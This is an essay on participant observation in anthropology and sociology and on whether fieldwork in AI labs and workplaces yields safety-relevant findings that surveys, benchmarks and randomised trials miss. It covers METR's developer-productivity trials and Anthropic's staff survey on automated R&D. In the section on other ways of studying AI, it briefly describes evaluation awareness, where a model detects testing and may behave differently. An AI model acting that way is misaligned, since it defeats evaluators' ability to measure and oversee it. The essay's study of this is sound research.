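# Ethnographic fieldwork in AI companies and in the places where AI is used

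## What is participant observation, and what did urban anthropology do with it?

In participant observation, a researcher spends a long time with a group, takes part in what it does, and records what its members say and do. It became the standard method of anthropology after Bronisław Malinowski spent much of the First World War living in the Trobriand Islands, off New Guinea. Ethnography is a wider practice that combines participant observation with interviews and documents, and the word also refers to the resulting written account. The field site is wherever the researcher spends this time, such as a village, an office or an online forum. An informant is a member of the group who explains it to the researcher, usually under a promise of confidentiality.

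Urban anthropologists took participant observation from villages to street corners, factories and city institutions. Researchers have since used it in companies that build artificial intelligence and in workplaces where people use AI. Because the method is slow and covers few people at a time, it is worth using there only if it finds things that quicker methods miss. For people worried about the dangers of AI, those findings must also be relevant to safety.

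### The steps of fieldwork

Researchers need someone to introduce them to a community, and it matters who does. William Foote Whyte, who began studying Boston's Italian North End in 1936, gained access through a settlement house, a charitable centre for slum residents. A social worker there introduced him to a young man he called Doc, who became his main informant. In 1983 Whyte told Peter Blanck, in *Transcript of an interview with William F. Whyte*, that this had been luck. The settlement house was a foreign enclave in the district, and most of the people he needed to meet were elsewhere. He said that, given another chance, he might have started with the local political organisation, which reached everywhere, despite its factional quarrels.

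What a researcher can see depends on the job he takes at the site. Whyte compared two men who had studied factories by working in them. Donald Roy took production jobs and learned a great deal about the workers beside him, but he could not leave his post. Melville Dalton worked as a clerk in a steel company, recording each man's output and calculating his pay, so he could move freely around a department of 80 to 100 men and also sit with the engineers and supervisors. A time-study man, who sets the piece rates, could have moved around just as freely, but the workers would have told him nothing. Taking a role can also turn into deception rather quickly. Dalton said he was studying psychology, because in the steel mills sociology sounded like socialism.

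The fieldworker then writes notes, ideally every day. Whyte rarely wrote in front of people, except to get a name, a date or a technical point right. Afterwards he reconstructed conversations from memory, along with where people stood and who moved towards whom. He thought this skill could be trained, so his students recorded an interview, wrote it up from memory, and checked their version against the tape for omissions and distortions.

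Deciding what belongs in the notes is harder. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz discussed this in *The Interpretation of Cultures* (1973), using an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Two boys each rapidly close one eyelid, one because of a twitch and the other to wink at a friend. A third boy imitates the wink to make fun of it. A camera would record three identical movements. "Thin description" covers only the movement, while "thick description" includes what it meant to the people who made it and saw it, which in these cases was nothing, a secret signal, and a joke about a secret signal. The researcher has to know the local code to write a thick description, which is one reason fieldwork takes months.

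Throughout fieldwork, the researcher compares what people say with what they do. Nader (2011) separates three things that an ethnographer might be recording: what people say they do, how the ethnographer sees them living, and how they want the ethnographer to know them. Whyte advised researchers to ask for examples, because people who make a general statement about someone's motives usually have a specific incident in mind. He conceded that a survey is cheaper if the researcher only wants to know attitudes. In workplaces, the gap between saying and doing often takes the form of a workaround, an unofficial practice that people use to get work done despite a rule or a tool. The observer effect, in which people behave differently because someone is watching, is another source of error. Fieldworkers hope that a long stay reduces it, since few people can keep up a performance for a year.

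A fieldworker starts to form an account of the group early, and may then notice only what fits it. A careful fieldworker therefore looks for counterexamples, such as an evening when the supposed leader was overruled, and changes the account if nothing explains them. In their textbook *Ingroup and Intergroup Relations*, the social psychologists Sherif and Sherif also recommend outside checks. A second observer who knows nothing about the group can rate its members independently, and the members can answer questions such as "Who gets things started among you?" Agreement between the observers doesn't prove that they are right, but it makes it less likely that the fieldworker imagined the pattern.

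Finally, the researcher leaves the site and writes up the study. Whyte applied for three more years of funding and was devastated to get only one. He later considered this one of the luckiest things that had happened to him, because a study of this kind "could go on forever". He told Blanck that researchers should settle at the start who will see drafts and who will hear the results, and should never tell one person what another has said. Researchers who promise feedback and then disappear make it harder for the next researcher to work at the site.

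### Whyte and the corner boys

Before the 1960s most anthropologists studied small communities and left cities to sociologists, especially those at the University of Chicago. In the 1920s students of Robert Park and Ernest Burgess produced books on hobos, gangs, the Jewish ghetto, and the rich and poor of Chicago's Near North Side. These sociologists, later called the Chicago School, did much of their work on foot, but several had the preconception that the slum was "disorganised". According to Andersson (2014), in *William Foote Whyte, Street Corner Society and Social Organization*, the term first described a phase that Polish migrants went through before settling into city life. Later writers used it for a permanent condition of the slum and its residents.

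Whyte had not read them. He was 22, with a degree in economics and a Harvard fellowship that let him study whatever he liked. His guide was Conrad Arensberg, a social anthropologist just back from fieldwork in rural Ireland, who taught him to approach the North End as if it were another society and to withhold moral judgement. The district was very crowded, with 23,411 people on 35 acres according to a 1934 count. Whyte lodged with an Italian-American family who ran a restaurant, later took a flat in the district with his wife Kathleen, and stayed in the field for three and a half years. He published the result, *Street Corner Society*, in 1943.

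At first he did not know what the book was about. His early plans covered history, economics, politics, religion, health and schooling, and he thought of the young men on the corner as a way into the real subject. He realized after about 18 months that they were the subject. *Untersuchungsbeispiel Streetcorner Boys* (2024), a German teaching text, connects the change to his going bowling and to a progress report that fell due at around the same time and forced him to notice how much he did not know.

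The group Whyte knew best, the Nortons, were mostly out of work. When he asked who their leader was, they said they had none and everyone had an equal say. Whyte checked this with a technique that Arensberg and a colleague, Eliot Chapple, taught their students, which was to record who started an activity and who went along with it. They also taught students to distinguish "pair events" from "set events". In a pair event, two people interact, and it is often hard to tell a request from an order. A set event involves three or more people, and the observer can see whose proposals the group acts on. A follower might suggest going somewhere, but the Nortons went only if Doc agreed or made some move to start.

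Other signs pointed the same way. Two or three clusters of men would merge into one when the leader arrived. If he was away, the group tended to split up around his lieutenants. A leader almost never borrowed from the men beneath him. When he needed money, he went first to the leaders of other gangs and then to his own lieutenants. Andersson reports that Whyte found this pattern in all five gangs he observed. Whyte called set events "infallible" evidence of influence. A lone observer can't be that certain, but the separate signs support one another.

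The bowling contest took place at the end of April 1938. With two exceptions, the men finished in order of their standing in the gang. In the book, Whyte attributes this to heckling. The others put a high-ranking man's bad bowling down to bad luck, but when a low-ranking man bowled well, they shouted that he was lucky and bowling over his head, and his good bowling generally stopped. One of the men, Frank, was good enough at baseball to play for a semi-professional team, but said he could not play properly among friends.

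Frank's case counts against the idea that good bowlers rose in the gang because they bowled well. So does the chart of the Nortons' ranking that Sherif and Sherif reproduce, because it describes the spring and summer of 1937, well before the contest, though Whyte may have drawn it up with hindsight. One evening's scores from a handful of men would prove very little by themselves, but they are persuasive because they fit much other evidence, such as the night when Doc confronted Tony, who was the better boxer, and Tony backed down.

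Whyte also stayed long enough to see the order break down. Doc ran for a minor political office with the gang's support, found that he could not afford the small treats expected of a candidate, and withdrew without telling his friends why. They assumed that he had sold out, and his standing fell. Quotewise's *William Foote Whyte*, a page of excerpts, includes Whyte's observation that the Nortons carried on much as before when two minor members stopped coming, but disintegrated when Doc and his lieutenant Danny dropped out. Another episode came close to an experiment. A member called Long John had begun to suffer from nightmares, and Whyte told Blanck that they ended once Doc had restored the social support Long John had lost. This is a single case with no comparison, so it is at most suggestive.

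When Whyte submitted the work as a doctoral thesis at Chicago, the sociologist Louis Wirth attacked him for failing to define the slum as disorganised. Whyte answered that the North End had plenty of organisation, but that it did not mesh with the society around it. He credited other Chicago researchers, including Frederic Thrasher, who wrote *The Gang*, with also having seen that slums were organised for the people in them. He admitted that his book has little about women. In the preface to the fourth edition, which appears in Portuguese in his *Sociedade de Esquina*, he acknowledged a critic, Marianne Boelen, who re-interviewed residents decades later and accused him of distortion.

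### From one corner to many places

Much of city life is harder to study than a gang that meets on the same corner every night, because it has no fixed meeting place. In the 1940s and 1950s Max Gluckman and the anthropologists around him, later known as the Manchester School, developed two ways of dealing with this in southern and central Africa. The first was to analyze a single event closely. Gluckman described the opening of a bridge in Zululand in 1938, at which Zulu and white guests celebrated together and then ate separately, and he traced each person's conduct back to the colonial order that had brought them there. The second was to follow ties between people regardless of group boundaries. A. L. Epstein had an assistant in the Copperbelt town of Ndola write down whom he met over several days, then used the list to work out the assistant's social network.

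Ulf Hannerz, a Swedish anthropologist, combined these traditions in *Exploring the City* (1980). He described city life as a collection of roles in five domains: household and kinship, making a living, recreation, neighbouring, and traffic, by which he meant dealings with passing strangers. Villagers tend to meet the same people in several domains, while city people often know each other in only one. A fieldworker who meets city people in one domain therefore sees only part of their lives. Whyte, for example, saw the corner boys at leisure and never studied the district's working conditions.

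The Nortons were in no position to keep Whyte out. In "Up the Anthropologist" (1972), Laura Nader asked why anthropologists wrote so much about the poor and so little about the banks, law firms and government agencies whose decisions shape the lives of the poor. She called for "studying up", fieldwork among people with more power than the researcher. Because such people can refuse access, Nader accepted that researchers might have to rely on documents, interviews and other available sources. It is unclear how much of participant observation remains when researchers use these sources instead, since Whyte learned nothing about the Nortons' leadership by asking them.

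George Marcus added a last extension in 1995 with an essay on ethnography across several sites. He argued that when the subject of a study moves, the researcher should follow it, whether it is a product, a conflict or a group of people. The drawback is less depth, since a year divided among four sites leaves three months for each.

### What fieldwork has to beat

Fieldwork on AI needs both extensions at once. A frontier lab, a company that trains the most capable AI models, has lawyers, secrets and a guarded entrance, so fieldwork there means studying up. People then use the models in hospitals, schools and offices that the lab's staff may never visit, so fieldwork has to extend to those places too.

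Researchers already have other ways to study AI and its use. In a survey, a researcher asks many people the same questions and counts the answers. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do, and a benchmark is a standardised evaluation with a score for comparing models. Evaluations have their own version of the observer effect, called evaluation awareness, in which a model detects that it is being tested and may act differently. Usage logs are a company's records of what users and models did on its system. They cover enormous numbers of people, but not what those people did elsewhere. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access to its staff and internal systems, which sounds much like a fieldworker.

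A finding is safety-relevant if it would change an estimate of a risk or a decision about a safeguard. Plenty of good ethnography is not safety-relevant. For example, a fieldworker at a lab might discover that engineers and policy staff never eat lunch together, which may be interesting, but no safeguard depends on it. Suppose instead that the lab's written rules let a safety team stop the release of a model, but over a year of meetings the fieldworker sees the team drop its objections whenever one particular executive disagrees. Anyone who had been counting on that team as a safeguard would have to reconsider how much to rely on it.

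## What can watching people catch that surveys and model tests miss?

The case for watching people is that they describe their own behaviour badly. If they described it well, a questionnaire could replace most of a year's fieldwork. Researchers call this the say-do gap, the difference between what people say they do and what they do. It matters for AI because companies and researchers have made some important judgements about AI simply by asking people.

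### LaPiere's letters

In the early 1930s the American sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a young Chinese couple. Prejudice against Asians was common and open, and he expected many businesses to turn them away. Only one of the 251 hotels, restaurants and campgrounds they visited refused them. Six months later he wrote to the same places and asked whether they would accept "members of the Chinese race" as guests. Of the 128 that answered, 118 said no, nine said it would depend, and one said yes.

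The study has obvious flaws. About half the businesses never replied. The person who opened the letter may not have been the person at the front desk. The couple also arrived with a white professor, while the letter asked about a race in general. So LaPiere may have compared how some people treated two particular guests with what other people thought about a racial group.

Scholars also disagree about what LaPiere was trying to show. The usual reading is that attitudes don't predict behaviour, but Dockery and Bedeian (1989), in *Attitudes versus actions*, call this a misinterpretation. For LaPiere, an attitude was a tendency to act in a certain way, so the hotels had shown their attitudes when they let the couple in, and the questionnaire failed to measure them. It instead collected what LaPiere called "a verbal response to a symbolic situation", a phrase quoted by Sechrest (2010) in *Not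 all attitudes are created equal*. On this reading, the hotels weren't necessarily hypocritical, but researchers still can't rely on questionnaire answers to predict what people will do.

The study would be hard to repeat today because an American hotel that sent such a refusal would be admitting to breaking federal law. *The Seminal Contribution of Richard LaPiere’s Attitudes vs Actions (1934) Research Study* (2010) calls it unreplicable.

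### The attitudinal fallacy and its critics

Jerolmack and Khan (2014), in *Talk Is Cheap*, named this mistake the attitudinal fallacy, which they define as "the error of inferring situated behavior from verbal accounts". They accuse many fellow sociologists of committing it routinely. Their best modern example is a 2005 study by Devah Pager and Lincoln Quillian of whether employers would hire black men with criminal records. Survey answers implied that 61.7% of employers would call such an applicant back, but only 14.7% did when young men posing as such applicants asked for work. These employers behaved worse than their answers suggested, whereas LaPiere's hotels had behaved better than their letters suggested, so a researcher can't simply assume that people flatter themselves and adjust the figures down.

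Jerolmack and Khan also call the survey answers useless for predicting what the employers did, meaning that employers who sounded more willing were no more likely to call back. *Do Employers “Walk the Talk” After All* treats the study as underpowered, with too few cases to detect a moderate link even if one existed, so the answers may have carried some information. This objection casts much less doubt on the gap between 61.7% and 14.7%, because that gap is so wide.

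People who give wrong answers are often not lying. Lois Dean observed factory workers and found that they exaggerated how often they went to union meetings when she asked them. She thought they had unknowingly answered a slightly different question, such as how often they pictured themselves going. In 1958 Whyte and John Dean argued that it is a mistake to look for a "real" attitude beneath what someone says. Their example was a young housewife who tells an interviewer that she believes in careful budgeting, then buys a dress she can't afford while shopping with a friend she competes with. She may have meant what she told the interviewer, but shopping with her friend put her in a different situation.

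Textbooks usually put interviews and ethnography together as "qualitative" methods. Jerolmack and Khan instead group methods by whether the researcher observes behaviour, as in ethnography, experiments and audits, or talk, as in interviews and surveys. This helps their case against interviews, but it also means that fieldwork has to compete with experiments, which can record the behaviour of far more people. They don't claim that ethnography is the best method for everything, and they accept people's answers as good evidence where researchers have shown that the answers predict behaviour. In studies of voting, for instance, the correlation between answers and behaviour has been as high as 0.85.

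Defenders of interviews replied that behaviour isn't the only thing worth knowing. Lamont and Swidler (2014), in *Methodological Pluralism and the Possibilities and Limits of Interviewing*, argue that an observer can see what people do and still be wrong about why. Two workers may react differently to the same order because one has relatives who would help in an emergency and the other has a prison record. An observer can't see either fact and may have to ask. Some behaviour, such as condom use, is also nearly impossible to observe.

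Lamont and Swidler's other strong point is that interviewers have more control over whom they compare. They can choose people who match in age, job and education but differ in the one respect they want to study, whereas fieldworkers mostly study whoever will accept them. Jay MacLeod compared a white and a black group of young men in one American housing project, and found the white group rebellious and the black group ambitious. Lamont and Swidler ask what he would have concluded if he had happened to meet ambitious white teenagers and black gang members. They concede that interviews make people's lives seem more coherent than they were, because people tell their stories in light of how things turned out.

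Cerulo (2014) wrote a milder reply, *Reassessing the Problem*, which suggested ways to moderate the critique. Tavory (2020), in *Interviews and Inference*, reports the argument that talk is itself a kind of action. That seems right, but it doesn't help anyone find out whether the factory workers went to the meetings.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Lamont and Swidler point out that classic ethnographers asked a great many questions, and Jerolmack and Khan say that competent ethnographers also collect people's accounts and check them against what they have seen. A researcher making a claim about people's behaviour needs either to observe it or to have evidence that their answers track what they do. She will usually have to talk to them to support a claim about their reasons.

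### Do programmers know whether AI makes them faster?

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, ran into the same problem when it studied programmers. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 experienced developers of open-source software, whose code anyone may read and add to. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

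Each developer listed real jobs that needed doing, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each job. The order matters because AI can inflate other measures of output without anyone getting more done, for example by writing longer code that does the same thing.

The developers completed 246 jobs, which took two hours on average. The jobs took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed that it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts' forecasts were less accurate than the developers', with economists predicting a cut of 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

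The developers had a fair idea of which jobs would take long. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, but they misjudged the tool's effect.

The trial also relied on self-reports to measure time, since the developers wrote down how long each job had taken. But a developer who says AI saved her 20% of her time is comparing the job with one she never did, rather than just reporting how long it took. The trial supplied that comparison by allowing AI on some jobs and forbidding it on others.

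METR also collected screen recordings, and its researchers hand-labelled 143 hours of them at a resolution of about ten seconds. With AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They spent a larger share writing prompts, waiting for output and checking it, and a somewhat larger share doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and reported that it didn't use their unwritten knowledge of their projects. The recordings are the part of the study closest to observation, and they give some idea of why the work took longer, although Becker and colleagues warn against relying on any single explanation.

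This randomised trial shows that self-report was a poor guide to AI's effect on speed, but it doesn't show that an ethnographer would have done better. A fieldworker who sat beside one of these developers for six months couldn't have seen the same job done without AI, and might well have come to believe in the speedup too.

The 19% figure also no longer describes current tools. It comes from the first half of 2025, when the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the original group's time by 18% and the new group's by 4%, though both uncertainty ranges included no effect.

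METR doesn't trust these estimates either, and thinks the true speedup was probably larger. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some jobs for the same reason, and one completed none of the jobs that the coin flip assigned to be done without AI. Lower pay, now $50 an hour, probably made this worse. The missing jobs are probably the ones where AI helps most.

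Later evidence points to a real speedup, but researchers disagree widely about its size. Epoch AI, a research group, examined the public code of OpenAI's programming tool Codex and found a small but growing share of days on which a contributor produced work that AI models estimated would take an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, but others at METR disagree. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of how much value AI added to their work, perhaps because they had the earlier trial in mind. So programmers may now be right that AI makes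 them faster, but their own estimates still aren't a good measure of how much.

### A survey of sixteen staff

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. A model able to do AI research could speed up the creation of still more capable models, leaving people less time to make them safe. Anthropic would normally have used evaluations to show that the model couldn't do such research, but it scored too well on most of the relevant ones for them to reveal its limits. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic therefore based its judgement mainly on a survey of 16 staff members.

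The key question in the staff survey was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who thought the chance was one in a thousand had to tick the same box as one who thought it was 45%. The table's heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". A note at the top of the survey said that it was a main input to deciding whether the model had reached ASL-4, a level at which Anthropic's policy calls for stronger safeguards.

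Five of the 16 at first gave some other answer. Anthropic messaged these five to clarify what they had meant, and disclosed that it had done so. It said they had either been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But Anthropic told METR in correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR expected the company to correct the report.

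METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations. It also objected more broadly, because its own trials had made it doubt whether people can judge how AI affects their work. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but asked for no redactions.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own evaluations of the model, and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Here METR learned more from testing the model than from the staff's answers. It also found most of the survey's faults by reading the questions and writing to the company, which didn't require an ethnographer. An observer could have described those five conversations and reported whether the employees changed their answers because they now understood the question or because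 their employer had asked them twice.

Anthropic followed the February report with another in August 2026. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi criticised the company for conceding objections at several points in the new report without changing its conclusions.

### What a benchmark leaves out

A harder test can fix saturation, at least for a while, but other gaps come from the way benchmarks work. Their makers give every model the same tasks and score the answers by the same rule, so that anyone can repeat the test and compare results. To do this, they have to leave out most of the setting in which people use the model.

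They leave out the user, for a start. Becker and colleagues note that benchmark tasks are typically self-contained and need little background knowledge, and that a program does the scoring. On some of the projects in their trial, they had preliminary evidence that AI agents working alone could often write the core of a fix correctly. But the agents typically left out documentation or important tests, or broke the project's style rules. A benchmark that only checks whether the code runs would pass such a fix, while the people who maintain the project would send it back. (These were agents from early 2025, and newer ones are much better.)

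Surveys and model tests also miss effects on the organisation. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes a 2025 survey in which most developers felt that AI had boosted their work, while automatic records showed a steep rise in the time spent reviewing code. By May 2026, such records covered 22,000 developers and showed that individual gains had persisted, but review time, bugs and incidents had all grown several times faster. A developer can therefore be right that she is faster while her team has more faults to deal with, and testing the model alone would show neither.

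Benchmark tasks stay the same, so they also can't show how people's work changes over time. Some developers in METR's second trial said they now attempted different kinds of work because of what AI was good at, and that they often started on something unrelated while an agent was running.

Finally, a score doesn't show the choices behind the test. In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2025), Hanna Wallach and colleagues divide measurement into four levels: a background concept, such as "reasoning", with all the meanings people attach to it; an explicit definition; an instrument, such as a set of questions with a scoring rule; and the resulting measurements. They complain that AI researchers often go straight from the concept to the instrument, so nobody gets to argue about the definition.

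Anthropic's staff survey can be broken down into the same parts. The concept was the ability to automate research, and the definition was the ability to replace an entry-level AI researcher within three months. The instrument was a questionnaire whose lowest box was "below 50%", and the measurement was that nobody ended up above that box. METR objected to the questionnaire and also to the definition, which surveying more people wouldn't have fixed. METR argued that a model that did all the experiments while humans chose the direction could speed up AI research enormously without automating all of it.

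Definitions cause particular trouble when the subject is culture. Mai AlKhamissi, Yunze Xiao and colleagues examined 20 cultural benchmarks for *Hire Your Anthropologist!*, a 2026 paper at the computational linguistics conference EACL. They identified six recurring problems, including treating each country as having one culture, neglecting differences within a culture, and using crude survey-style questions. A model could do well on such a test by memorising facts about national customs and still be unable to tell the wink from the twitch in Geertz's example.

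Benchmarks are still useful. They leave out the setting, so another laboratory can repeat them, which isn't possible with a year of fieldwork.

### What observation is good for

Trials are better than fieldwork at measuring the effect of a tool, and evaluations are better at measuring what a model can do. Observation is suited to other kinds of fact, which people tend not to report, sometimes because they have stopped noticing them:

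- Gaps between a rule and what people do. In a small Kansas community that Jerolmack and Khan describe, residents said publicly that drinking was wrong and voted to keep the town dry, and many of them drank moderately at home. A survey would have recorded the rule.
- Workarounds. One developer in METR's second trial avoided submitting jobs that AI could finish in two hours and that would take 20 by hand, in case the coin forbade AI. METR heard about this because the developer admitted it, and people don't always admit such things.
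- Silences. A survey can only ask about what its author has thought of. Someone who attends the meetings may notice that nobody ever discusses a particular risk, or that an engineer who used to object has stopped.
- Gradual drift. If reviewers check AI-written code a little less carefully every month, none of them may be able to say when they stopped checking it properly, but a fieldworker has dated notes. Lamont and Swidler warn that a year or two may still be too short to see slow changes.
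- How a number came to be produced. Anthropic disclosed that it had gone back to five employees about their answers, but readers of the final figure can't tell what was said to them.

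## How far can a finding from one field site be trusted?

Suppose a fieldworker spends a year in a hospital and finds that nurses routinely click past an AI system's warnings without reading them. A sceptic might object that other hospitals could be different, only one person saw this, nobody can rerun the year to check, and the nurses may have behaved differently because a stranger was watching. In *The Extended Case Method* (1998), the sociologist Michael Burawoy lists four rules behind such objections. A researcher should avoid changing what she studies, select data by consistent criteria, work in a way that others can repeat, and study a typical case. He admits that his own fieldwork in Zambian copper mines broke all four.

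### One site is a sample of one

Some fieldworkers try to answer the first objection by choosing a typical site. Small (2009) argues in *How many cases do I need?* that this can't work. He imagines a student called Bill who wants to know how poverty affects births outside marriage. Bill uses the census to find a neighbourhood that looks average for a poor area, studies it in depth, and concludes that his findings hold for poor neighbourhoods in general.

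Small compares this to finding an average American, a married woman of 36 who finished high school and earns $36,911 a year, and asking her whether Turkey should join the European Union. Nobody would treat her answer as the country's, and interviewing her for another 200 hours wouldn't help. Similarly, a second year in the hospital would teach the fieldworker more about that hospital but not how many others are like it. To learn that, the fieldworker would need a survey. Small calculates that a random sample of 385 people is enough to estimate the answer to one yes-or-no question to within five percentage points.

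But a single case can show that something exists. This is useful because people often defend a safeguard with a claim that allows no exceptions, such as "a nurse reads every warning". If nurses on one ward don't read them, that claim is false for the hospital.

A single case can also suggest an explanation to test elsewhere. Here Small builds on Clyde Mitchell, an anthropologist of the Manchester School. Suppose Bill notices that after a crime, residents with family nearby get together to do something about it, while the others stay indoors. He can propose that people's reaction to crime depends on their ties to the place. He might be wrong, but what he saw gives him a reason to expect the same elsewhere. If he only sees people using cocaine openly in his neighbourhood, he has no reason to think that they do so in the average poor neighbourhood.

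For the nurses, the equivalent claim would be that they stop reading warnings once most earlier ones have turned out to be false. A researcher would then look for counterexamples, which fieldworkers call negative cases, such as a nurse who has seen many false alarms and still reads every warning, or a ward with few false alarms where the nurses ignore the warnings anyway. Small recommends choosing each new case for what it could add to the explanation, and continuing until new cases bring few surprises. But he works this out for interviews. A researcher can interview 35 people in a few months, while spending a year at each of 35 hospitals would take a whole career.

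### What a fieldworker is likely to see

Even within one site, a fieldworker can miss things. If a practice occurs on 5% of days, she has a 95% chance of missing it on any one day, but only about a 5% chance (0.95^60) of missing it on all of 60 days. Sixty working days is roughly three months, so a fairly short stay is usually enough to observe a practice that common.

A fieldworker at one site can easily miss rare failures. Suppose an AI system makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 decisions on average, and she watches it make 2,000 decisions. Her chance of seeing at least one error is 1 − 0.9999^2000, or about 18%.

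If she sees no errors, she can still put an upper limit on the error rate. The limit is the rate *p* at which she would have only a 5% chance of seeing 2,000 decisions without an error. Solving (1 − *p*)^2000 = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/2,000, or about one in 667, so her clean record can't rule out an error rate 15 times as high as the true one. To lower the limit to one in 10,000, she would have to watch about 30,000 decisions without seeing an error, which would take 15 years if the first 2,000 took her one year.

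These calculations assume independence, meaning that whether something happens on one day or in one decision doesn't affect its chance of happening in another. Real practices often bunch together. A practice that occurs on 12 of the 240 days in a working year again occurs on 5% of them. But if those 12 days are consecutive, perhaps because staff cut corners just before a product release, a fieldworker who arrives at a random time and stays for 60 straight days has only about a 30% chance of being there for any of them. She would do better to spread her visits over the year, or to ask when the busy periods are. Bunching matters for decisions too. If an AI system fails only on patients with an unusual condition, and the ward never admits such patients, watching the ward for longer won't reveal the failure.

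Fieldwork can find hidden practices that are common, but it can't rule out rare failures. This is a serious limitation for people worried about AI, since many of the failures they fear are rare or haven't happened yet. But some rare failures have common causes. A fieldworker probably won't be there when a nurse clicks past an important warning, but she can see that the nurses have stopped reading the warnings.

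### When people know that someone is watching

The arithmetic also assumes that people behave the same way whether or not the fieldworker is there. If they avoid the practice on half the days when they would otherwise have done it, her chance of seeing it in 60 days falls only from 95% to about 78%. But if they avoid it whenever she is around, she could stay for years and never see it.

An observer can also change how people act without causing them to hide anything. Whyte reports that Doc, his main informant among the corner boys, complained that he used to act on instinct but now had to think about how he would explain his actions to Whyte. Whyte also changed events more directly when he once voted four times in the same election, which was a federal crime. Several colleagues advised him to leave this out of his account of the fieldwork, but he thought future fieldworkers should know about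 such mistakes.

Burawoy had a larger effect on his site, where he helped preserve the racial hierarchy he was studying. He took a job in the personnel research unit of Zambia's copper industry in 1968, while the industry was trying to combine the separate pay scales of black and white workers. The managers wanted a system that looked fair but kept the existing order of jobs within each group. A firm of consultants had failed to produce one, but Burawoy, who had a mathematics degree, did so using linear programming, a technique for finding the best solution within a set of constraints.

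Part of his defence is that surveys have the same problem. In one telephone survey, some black respondents took their black interviewers for white, and those who did gave more conciliatory answers. He also argues that a researcher can learn from the disturbance she causes, because stress exposes much about an institution. This is sometimes true. A fieldworker learns something if a company lets her attend every meeting except the one about a particular product. But the disturbance doesn't help her estimate how often people do a thing when she isn't there. The similar problem in AI models, evaluation awareness, has different causes and may need different remedies.

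### Explaining a site by what lies outside it

The extended case method, which Burawoy adopted from the Manchester School, is a different response to the objection that a study covers only one site. The fieldworker asks what outside forces produce what she sees at the site, and revises an existing theory where it doesn't fit the case.

Under colonial rule, the colour bar in the Zambian mines meant that no black employee could have authority over a white one. Four years after independence, the government's figures showed good progress in replacing white staff with Zambians. Burawoy saw from inside the industry how managers met the government's targets while keeping the colour bar. They handed the personnel department to Zambians but took away its powers, especially over white employees. They also promoted white mine captains to newly created posts, where the captains kept many of their old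 powers, so the Zambians who replaced them had the same title but much less authority.

Burawoy then asked why nobody stopped this. The unions mostly represented less skilled miners, who cared more about wages than about who became a supervisor. The government depended on copper revenue, and it saw white managers on three-year contracts as less of a political threat than a powerful group of Zambian managers.

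Small objects that Burawoy's way of generalising relies on a theory of how society as a whole works, so a reader who doesn't accept that theory has learned about only one case. Small is right that somebody would have to check other industries, but Burawoy's explanation gives that person some idea of where to look, namely wherever an employer has to meet a target that none of the powerful parties wants to enforce.

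Whether a finding from one AI company is likely to hold at others depends partly on its cause. Suppose safety reviewers at one lab approve models too quickly because a rival is about to release its own. Other labs have rivals too, so it would be reasonable to look for the same problem there. If the reviewers rush because they fear one bad-tempered manager, there is much less reason to expect the problem elsewhere.

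### Going back to the same place

Another researcher can't repeat fieldwork exactly, but she can return to the site. In 1974 Burawoy began working as a machine operator in a Chicago factory and found that the sociologist Donald Roy had worked in the same plant 30 years earlier. Burawoy compared their experiences in *Revisits* (2003), which Di Virgilio, Elbert and colleagues (2010) abridged in Spanish as *Revisitas*. Roy had described authoritarian bosses and workers who helped one another, while Burawoy found more relaxed bosses and workers who were hostile to one another.

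Burawoy considered four reasons why two such accounts might differ. The observers might have had different relations with the workers, since Roy was an experienced factory hand and Burawoy was a graduate student from England. They might have seen the plant through different theories, since Burawoy was a Marxist and Roy wasn't. The factory might have been at different points in a regular cycle, because managers alternated between enforcing the rules and relaxing them. Or outside forces might have changed the factory.

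Burawoy settled on outside forces as the explanation. A multinational had bought the plant and sheltered it from competition, and American unions and employers had developed new ways of bargaining. He ruled out the difference in theories because Roy's factory still looked coercive when he applied his own theory to Roy's evidence. He had observed the same cycles as Roy, but also some entirely new rules, which a cycle couldn't explain. His case against the first explanation is weaker. He says both men saw all the operators sharing a common experience, but that claim also relies on what the two observers reported.

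Burawoy later found a mistake in his own work. He had treated the factory's new system as the settled form of advanced capitalism, but soon after he left, global competition and the Reagan government's attack on the unions destroyed it. A second fieldworker at an AI company will meet this problem much sooner. After two years the models, the staff and the rules may all be different, so if she disagrees with the first fieldworker, it will be hard to tell whether one of them was wrong.

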